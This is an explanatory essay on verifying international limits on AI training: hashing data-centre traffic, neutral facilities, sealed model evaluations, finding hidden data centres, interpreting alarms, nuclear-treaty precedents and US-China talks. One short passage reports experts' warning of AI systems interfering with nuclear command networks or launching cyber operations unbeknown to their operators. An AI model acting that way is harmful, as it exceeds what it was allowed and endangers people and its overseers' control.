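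*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device at the data centre's outer boundary that would hash all traffic to and from the internet and send only the hashes to the verifier. Months later, the verifier could pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. The operator would have to store all the traffic until then.

The design deals with suspicious suppliers by having no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the operator gets its own copy of everything the device sends to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The device would also rewrite the parts of each message's header that a cheat could use to hide information.

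Checks on a data centre's network connections are meant to make it infeasible to send out the results of a secret training run unnoticed. They would not prevent the run itself, but a model that nobody can take out or use remotely is worth much less. Guards would have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Re-running declared work requires the real weights and data, which no developer will hand to a rival state. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and secure together, and that neither controls. The operator being checked would submit a hash of its data first and send in the data itself later. The facility would check that the data matched the hash, run the verifier's tests and release only the results.

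Baker and colleagues describe a smaller "trusted cluster" whose chips the verifier supplies and protects, to guard against rigged results. The operator controls what leaves the room, to guard against theft of model weights. The operator can search people on their way out, block radio signals with metal shielding and limit the computers to a small amount of output, such as "pass" or "fail", which can carry very little information about the weights.

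The verifier may want to use the same type of chip as the operator but distrust the chip's supplier. It could ask the operator to convert the code for different hardware, then check whether the results roughly agree. It could also imitate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it would work only for very small samples.

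A facility like this would be an extremely attractive target for spies, especially if several developers sent their best models there. The verifier could reduce the potential loss, though not remove the risk, by asking for small samples and allowing a delay so that the weights are less valuable by the time they arrive.

### Was the tested model the real one?

The same tools could solve a problem that Apollo Research has at OpenAI, where it has to trust that the checkpoints it receives are genuine. Suppose a developer says its latest model passed a test for help with biological weapons. The verifier wants to confirm that this is the model in use, without seeing its weights. It could proceed like this:

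1. The developer gives the verifier a hash of the weights.
2. The developer puts the weights, and the verifier puts its test questions, into a sealed environment. This could be the neutral data centre or chips with confidential computing. Both sides have already read the program that will run there.
3. The program computes the hash of the weights it has received and stops if it doesn't match. Otherwise it runs the test and issues a signed result that includes the hash.
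4. Chips in the live service certify the hash of the weights they are running. Alternatively, the verifier picks logged questions and answers from the service at random and re-runs them in the sealed environment.

If everything matches, the developer tested the model it is using. The verifier has learned a hash and a test result. The developer can't train the model to pass because it hasn't seen the questions.

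If the developer adjusts a single weight after the test, however, the hash changes completely, and the verifier can't tell from the hash whether the change was a minor fix or a new model. Developers update their models often, so the agreement would have to state which changes require a new test. It should also cover the instructions and tools that come with the model, because the same weights may be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

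The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Existing confidential computing may be good enough between parties that broadly trust each other, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

### What exists today

| Part | Current state | What it still needs |
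|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale in some AI chips, and the subject of a pilot | Security that can resist a hostile state |
| Re-running training segments | Research methods | A reliable way to recognise fake records |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips in 2026 | Tests on large clusters and against cheats who adapt |
| Limits on hidden compute from power readings | A mathematical bound, published in 2026 | Trials in working data centres |
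| Hashing all traffic at the boundary | A design from June 2026 | A working device, which might take a small team a few months |
| Saving weights at random through firmware | A proposal from 2023 | Support from chipmakers |
| Neutral data centre | Unbuilt | A detailed plan and an agreement between states |

Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods need years of research, but think states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

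The disagreement is largely about access. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that any checks must protect those secrets. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that states can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could look at the operator's code for a limited time, which would help them interpret power readings.

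Their most practical idea doesn't require access to code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. At about 200 bytes per token, including overhead, sending 10,000 tokens a second takes 2 megabytes per second. To train a model with 200 billion parameters across several groups by the ordinary method, each group would have to share updates of about 400 gigabytes. At 2 megabytes per second, one exchange would take more than two days, and a training run needs thousands of them. But researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time, which might eventually slow lawful work too.

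## Could a secret data centre be found?

A verifier can check what a data centre computes only if it knows where the data centre is. A state that wanted to break a limit on training could open all its declared sites to inspectors and train the forbidden model somewhere else.

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a treaty would probably fail first at finding secret data centres. Inspectors can watch a known chip in a small data centre as well as in a large one, and nearly all new AI chips come from a few factories. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find.

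### Whose permission each method needs

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups. Five need no consent from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. Three depend on inspectors being allowed into data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The other two need special hardware that lets chips report their location or any forbidden use.

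Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, so the search has to start with methods that need no consent. States have long accepted such checks. The first few US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties relied entirely on them, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows wording from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors.

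"No consent" is slightly overstated, though. Getting a utility's records requires either persuading it to share them or stealing them, and a state can close its airspace to foreign aircraft.

### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. The research organisation Epoch AI catalogues large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Infrared images can also help, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. But Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from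 other data centres.

The images can also reveal a site's size. On one building at a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Such estimates can be wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI's researchers once got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

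Smaller sites look more ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array on a building this small would stand out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

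Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. Their evidence is Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites is a tiny sample. A program that catches half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true cut-off could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If the program checked a million buildings across a country and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, investigators would have 1,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and that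 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Some larger sites also appear hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Even if each chip had only half the computing power of an H100, 20,000 of them would make a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found buildings of this type in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon was building there. Its researchers looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A state that was building in secret would try to avoid both public reports of the construction and a familiar building design. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

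A state could make a data centre harder to find by building it underground or releasing its heat into a large body of water. Seismic sensors can detect underground activity only from close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten think that it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

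### Electricity records

A data centre uses a lot of electricity and, unlike most offices and shops, uses nearly as much at night as during the day. An analyst could search a utility's records for customers with a large, steady demand that no declared activity explains. Wasil and colleagues compare this to economists' use of electricity consumption to question China's growth figures.

A secret data centre that draws 10 MW would have to be told apart from cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and ordinary data centres. In 2023, researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of this size, which is probably an undercount. An intelligence agency could check every site on a list of that length. At 1 MW, the list would also include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kW it would include millions of businesses in the US alone.

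A state could avoid leaving utility records by generating its own electricity. The records are still useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW day and night deserves a closer look. If satellites missed 30% of hidden sites and electricity records missed 50%, only 15% would escape both, provided the two kinds of failure were unrelated. The share would probably be higher in practice, because a state that hides its cooling is likely to hide its power supply too.

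### Following the chips

A verifier could also count the world's AI chips and look for any that are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide can be traced to an owner, and that catalogued data centres hold 15% of the total. Both figures come from Epoch AI and are less certain than they seem.

The 20.2 million appear to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The researchers attributed 15.7 million to owners by estimating total sales and dividing them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, rather than by tracking individual chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the data don't show which countries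 the chips are in.

The catalogue began with 13 sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, up from the earlier figure of 15%. The share rose as researchers added sites, so neither figure shows how much they could eventually find. Most of the sites are in the US, where companies announce their projects and local governments often publish permits, so finding them is weak evidence that anyone could find a site that a government was hiding.

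That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. In the data, 1.12 million of them belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other buyers, including smaller cloud companies and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A comment on the forum post *Additional research for Plan A* cites a similar median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection.

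The upper limit assumes that known owners aren't hiding anything, but a government could ask a well-known company to run its secret site. The count of Chinese chips also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. The figure is very uncertain, but that many chips would be enough for a large secret site.

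New chips are much easier to track. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A registry could track each chip by serial number from the factory onwards, and inspectors could check that the chip arrived at a declared data centre. They could also count a factory's printing machines to estimate the most chips it could make.

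Chips could also help to prove where they are. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If a chip stops replying, inspectors have a reason to ask where it is. But someone who extracted the key could reply from a different place, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent such tampering. Millions of chips already in use also lack built-in tracking.

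Customs and bank records can fill some of the gaps. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, the surplus may be in an undeclared one. But smugglers can use shell companies to disguise purchases, and customs records don't cover chips made domestically. The second problem is growing in China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

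If tracking worked for every new chip, a verifier would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began.

### How small a site could break a treaty?

The size of the site a verifier has to find depends on the limit the treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers. These four are the draft international agreement and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The chip counts in brackets assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

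| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 chips) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 chips) |
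| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 chips) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 chips) |

The strictest ban on training is a thousand times lower than the loosest. To see what this means for detection, imagine a hidden site with 1,000 chips running at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The same calculation gives these times for other sites and limits:

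| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to break a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Doing it in a useful time would take something like 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 chips could break it in a month, and satellites probably wouldn't find them. A verifier would be even less likely to find every undeclared group of 16 H100s from the outside.

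The real times could be about half as long. Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses. Any limit would also have to fall over time as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

A strict limit can still make sense if a run slightly above it isn't yet dangerous, because a verifier could then miss a small violation without disaster. But stating the limit precisely in a treaty doesn't guarantee that a verifier could enforce it.

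### Training across many sites

A state could also divide a training run among several sites that are each too small to attract attention. Ten sites of 1,000 chips have the same computing power as one site of 10,000, but each site draws only about 1 MW. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient, though researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend to make thresholds harder to enforce. Their analysis leaves out consumer chips, which could make the problem worse if developers learned to use large numbers of them.

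A verifier therefore can't dismiss small sites one at a time, because together they could exceed the limit. But every extra site gives a cheat another building to supply and staff, and the discovery of one could expose the rest. If each of ten sites had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance that the verifier would find at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a state spread its secret computing across ten data centres, each with an independent 2% chance of being found, the chance that at least one would be found would be about 18%. Spreading out therefore works best for a state that can make each site almost impossible to notice.

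### People who know

A small data centre may look like a supermarket in satellite images, but its staff know what it is. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work.

A whistleblower programme has to make it safe and worthwhile to come forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection, money and cooperation between countries. Their model is a US programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016, the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in a case that three whistleblowers had brought to light. The three received $83 million.

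That programme works partly because the American government wants to hear about the crime. An engineer at a secret state data centre would be informing on her own government, which could monitor her phone, stop her from travelling and threaten her family. Job protection would be worthless to her. She would need a safe way out of the country, and her family might too. The draft *International Agreement* says that states may need a further agreement for AI whistleblowing to count as a ground for claiming persecution.

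Fear of punishment and small teams can greatly reduce the chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret data centre. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 22%. If the state also keeps the secret to 50 people, it falls to about 2.5%.

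Inspectors could regularly interview staff at declared sites in person, so that staff would not have to come forward themselves and meeting an inspector would not single anyone out as an informant. Staff can also reveal a violation by accident, for example if two engineers give different accounts of where a colleague now works. To protect legitimate secrets, the two sides could agree on a narrow set of questions in advance.

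Interviews can help reveal a secret data centre only if inspectors can speak to the right people. A state that punishes informants could coach its staff, listen in on interviews, and keep anyone who knows about the site off the interview list. Inspectors could partly get around this by tracking where leading AI researchers work. A well-known specialist who stops publishing and has no clear employer would be worth asking about, though she may have retired.

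Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computer networks without the suspected state granting them access. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, which already do it, because an international agency with permission to spy would create new risks for its members. In the draft *International Agreement*, the US and China each run their own verification effort and receive everything that the treaty's joint technical body learns.

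A careful state can limit what intelligence agencies find. Most of the distinctive network traffic from a training run stays inside the data centre, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Agencies then depend more on human sources, who face the same dangers as whistleblowers. Countries without strong intelligence services would have to rely on what other countries chose to tell them.

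A tip or a satellite image may provide an address, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm what is there. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", which a suspicious member can request at short notice, and Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres. The notice would have to be very short if the suspected site were a container with 100 chips, because the state could drive it away.

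## How much certainty is enough, and what does it cost in secrets?

No check on a data centre, declared or hidden, gives complete certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the US government asked for seven. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

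Suppose, to illustrate what the two sides were arguing over, that there are 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. If five are tests, the chance of finding at least one is 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. The two sides would still have to judge whether a 60% risk of exposure would deter a government from cheating, and whether raising it to 92% is worth four more visits by people who might be spies.

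### How to read an alarm

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 training runs, and one of them breaks the rules. Its test catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of lawful runs. On average, the number of alarms will be

(1 × 0.9) + (999 × 0.01) ≈ 11

Only about one alarm in twelve is real. The test is fairly accurate, but lawful runs so outnumber violations that even a 1% error rate produces ten false alarms.

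An alarm is more likely to be real when cheating is more common. If one run in 100 breaks the rules, about 48% of alarms are real, and if one in ten does, about 91% are. Nobody knows the true share in advance, so an official who trusts the other state could put the chance of a violation at 8% after the same alarm that leads a less trusting colleague to put it at 91%, and both could have done the arithmetic correctly.

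A second check greatly reduces false alarms. If the verifier applies another test of the same accuracy to the runs that failed the first, about 89% of those that fail both will be real violations. However, the chance of catching a given violation falls from 90% to 81%. Both figures assume that the two tests make unrelated errors, but an unusual lawful job might set off false alarms on both a power meter and a network tap.

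A state that receives an ambiguous alarm should therefore usually investigate before it accuses anyone. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *M* the harm from letting a real violation go, and *F* the harm from accusing an honest state. An accusation makes sense when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If one alarm in twelve is real, an alarm justifies an accusation only if a missed violation would do more than 11 times as much harm as a false accusation. A private question or a routine visit does much less damage than an accusation, so weaker evidence can justify it.

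Investigations take time, though, and a secret site with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, while governments were still corresponding about it. A treaty should set a deadline for each step and state what happens if a government doesn't answer. The War on the Rocks essay also recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

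AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts about AI systems interfering with a nuclear command network or launching a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Inspections would be too slow to help. A direct line between the governments would help, but the person at the other end might be lying or, like OpenAI's managers in July, might not yet know what their own systems had done.

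### How earlier treaties dealt with doubt

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expresses the doubt it can accept in kilograms. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much, in a form ready for weapons use, within about a month. Its main method is material accounting:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

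If a nuclear plant's records don't match its measurements, somebody may have taken material or the measurements may be slightly off. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. A verifier who adds up a large data centre's computing has the same problem, because the error can be large enough to hide an entire secret training run.

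The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, which saves inspectors from measuring the contents again.

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had been inspecting regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states declare much more of their nuclear activity and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also swab buildings for microscopic particles that can reveal uranium enrichment. But the protocol applies only to states that agree to it, and some haven't.

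New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, let the US and Russia each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. The quota limited how much each side could see, and either could inspect without accusing the other of anything. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the rules didn't prevent Russia from suspending its participation for political reasons in 2023.

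Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, though the host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over access. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the government that made it looks foolish and may face a challenge in return.

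An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections could face the same reluctance, especially if most alarms were false. A quota of visits suits weak evidence better, because the verifier can use one to follow up a doubtful alarm without telling anyone why it chose that site.

### Which nuclear tools work for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She judged them on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political will and how soon they could be ready. Three of her examples show the range:

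| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because nobody's consent is necessary |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers, for example on compute use or incidents | Medium, because developers have to be willing |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand one |

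The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. The database is easy to build because it contains only what somebody has already made public, but it would still help catch contradictions. The IAEA compares public information with what states declare and what its inspectors measure, and Krawec recommends using overlapping sources in the same way for AI.

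The equipment list would probably reveal the most, and its low rating has little to do with technology. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which comes as powders and solutions and sticks to the inside of pipes. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

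Many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, as Krawec acknowledges, and these are the hardest to adapt. Plutonium that leaves a store still exists somewhere, and inspectors can weigh it if they find it. A computation leaves no material to weigh or swab, and a chip used last month for a forbidden run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The run used power and gave off heat, but unless someone outside the operator's control recorded that at the time, the main evidence left is the operator's own logs and any model it kept. An AI verifier therefore needs equipment in place before a violation starts, whereas nuclear inspectors can sometimes find traces years later.

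Seals only partly carry over to AI chips. A seal can show that nobody has removed a chip from its rack, but not what the chip is computing. A seal works much better on a rack that is switched off, because a chip without power computes nothing.

### The price in secrets

Verifiers could reduce their doubt by looking more closely at what a data centre does, but that may reveal more than the host can safely share. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, and the War on the Rocks essay applies their argument to AI. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to believe that the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access reassures one side without endangering the other, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

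The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who enters the plant to find out may also see a company's trade secrets. This difficulty, along with disputes over biodefence and export controls, helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

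AI data centres share features with both. They are big industrial buildings, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a verifier might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what job they were running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

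Even a very narrow check can reveal secrets. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work. Suppose a rival state collects these results every day. For months about 60% of the chips are busy, then 98% are busy for 70 days, and a new model appears two months later. The rival can estimate when the training run started, how much compute it used and how long the developer spent on testing.

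The verifier could ask for less, such as a single statement every three months on whether any run had exceeded the limit. That would keep the developer's schedule secret, but a violation could go unnoticed for up to three months. Better analysis doesn't remove this conflict, because the same AI tools that help a verifier spot a forbidden run can also help it work out secrets from harmless-looking data, including data it stored years earlier.

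The most promising reply is that confidential computing can ease the trade-off by giving verifiers an answer without revealing the secret, much as the covers on New START's warheads let inspectors count them without seeing the design. The War on the Rocks essay calls this property "filterability". It sensibly adds that the inspected state must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. But the essay concedes that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The poor security record of today's chips is a good reason to doubt that it would.

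Another reply is that some of the secrets aren't worth much. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges companies to publish more about their training compute, data and model architecture. It argues that most frontier developers in the US and China probably already understand the general technical picture, so disclosure is unlikely to change the balance between them. That is plausible for broad figures but less convincing for details, since Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR staff working inside the company.

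States could also give up some computing instead of secrets. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better technical tools would then allow the data centres to be switched back on. David admits to not being an expert, but the reasoning is sound. An inspector who only has to confirm that the power is off learns almost nothing about the models. But the chips couldn't do lawful work either, which would be an enormous cost to companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

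All of this assumes that both states want a deal. The War on the Rocks essay considers a modest one, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and may then carry them out under monitoring, so that both get some warning of what the other is building. But a state that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has good reason to refuse, however reliable the verification, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

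### Where the US and China stand

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't publicly agreed on any way to check each other's conduct.

China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* said that the US had not yet issued a matching statement, and warned that disputes over access, verification and security could derail the talks. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September.

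Later that month, both governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Alongside the channel for AI incidents, they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session due in November. Neither passage mentions verification. The channel could still help with verification, since a government that receives an ambiguous alarm needs a way to ask about it privately.

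On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. This modest aim is useful because two states can't verify a rule on testing until they agree on what a proper test is. Comparing methods also exposes far less than opening a data centre.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's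 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what they would contain, when they would come or how they would apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

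Other signs are less encouraging. Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. That position would make it hard to win support for an international inspectorate. Three days before the meeting, his administration also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, despite Chinese objections.

Those limits affect one of the main incentives for accepting inspections. In Belfield's plan for an international AI agency, only countries with certified rules on frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. That might persuade a country that depends on imports, but Bessent says China is building up its own chip industry and so has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy. If he is right, access to chips like the H200 won't be enough to persuade China, though access to better ones might be.

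Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each side could check. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop tools that both would trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The governments could begin that work together before they agree on any limits, using test equipment so that neither has to let the other into a working data centre.

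## If everyone keeps the rules, does the harm fall?

Suppose the US and China agreed to cap large training runs, and both verifiably complied. AI could still become more dangerous, because parties can follow a rule that does little to reduce the harm it was meant to address. Researchers on environmental treaties have studied this gap between compliance and effectiveness since the 1990s.

Greene (1994), in *On Verifiability, and How it Could Matter for International Environmental Agreements*, splits verifiability into whether outsiders can monitor an activity and whether they can compare what they see with the rule. A treaty could do well on both and still regulate the wrong thing. Greene adds that some researchers judge a treaty's effectiveness by whether it changes what governments do and others by whether it helps solve the problem, and a treaty can pass one test and fail the other.

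Sand (1996) argues in *Institution-Building to Assist Compliance with International Environmental Law* that states hardly ever break environmental treaties on purpose. Drawing on the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, he attributes most violations to unclear rules, states that lack the means to comply, and treaties that don't adapt when circumstances change. If that is right, clearer rules and practical help will do more good than punishment. The argument probably applies only partly to AI, because a government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance has a much stronger motive to cheat than one that has to replace the coolant in refrigerators.

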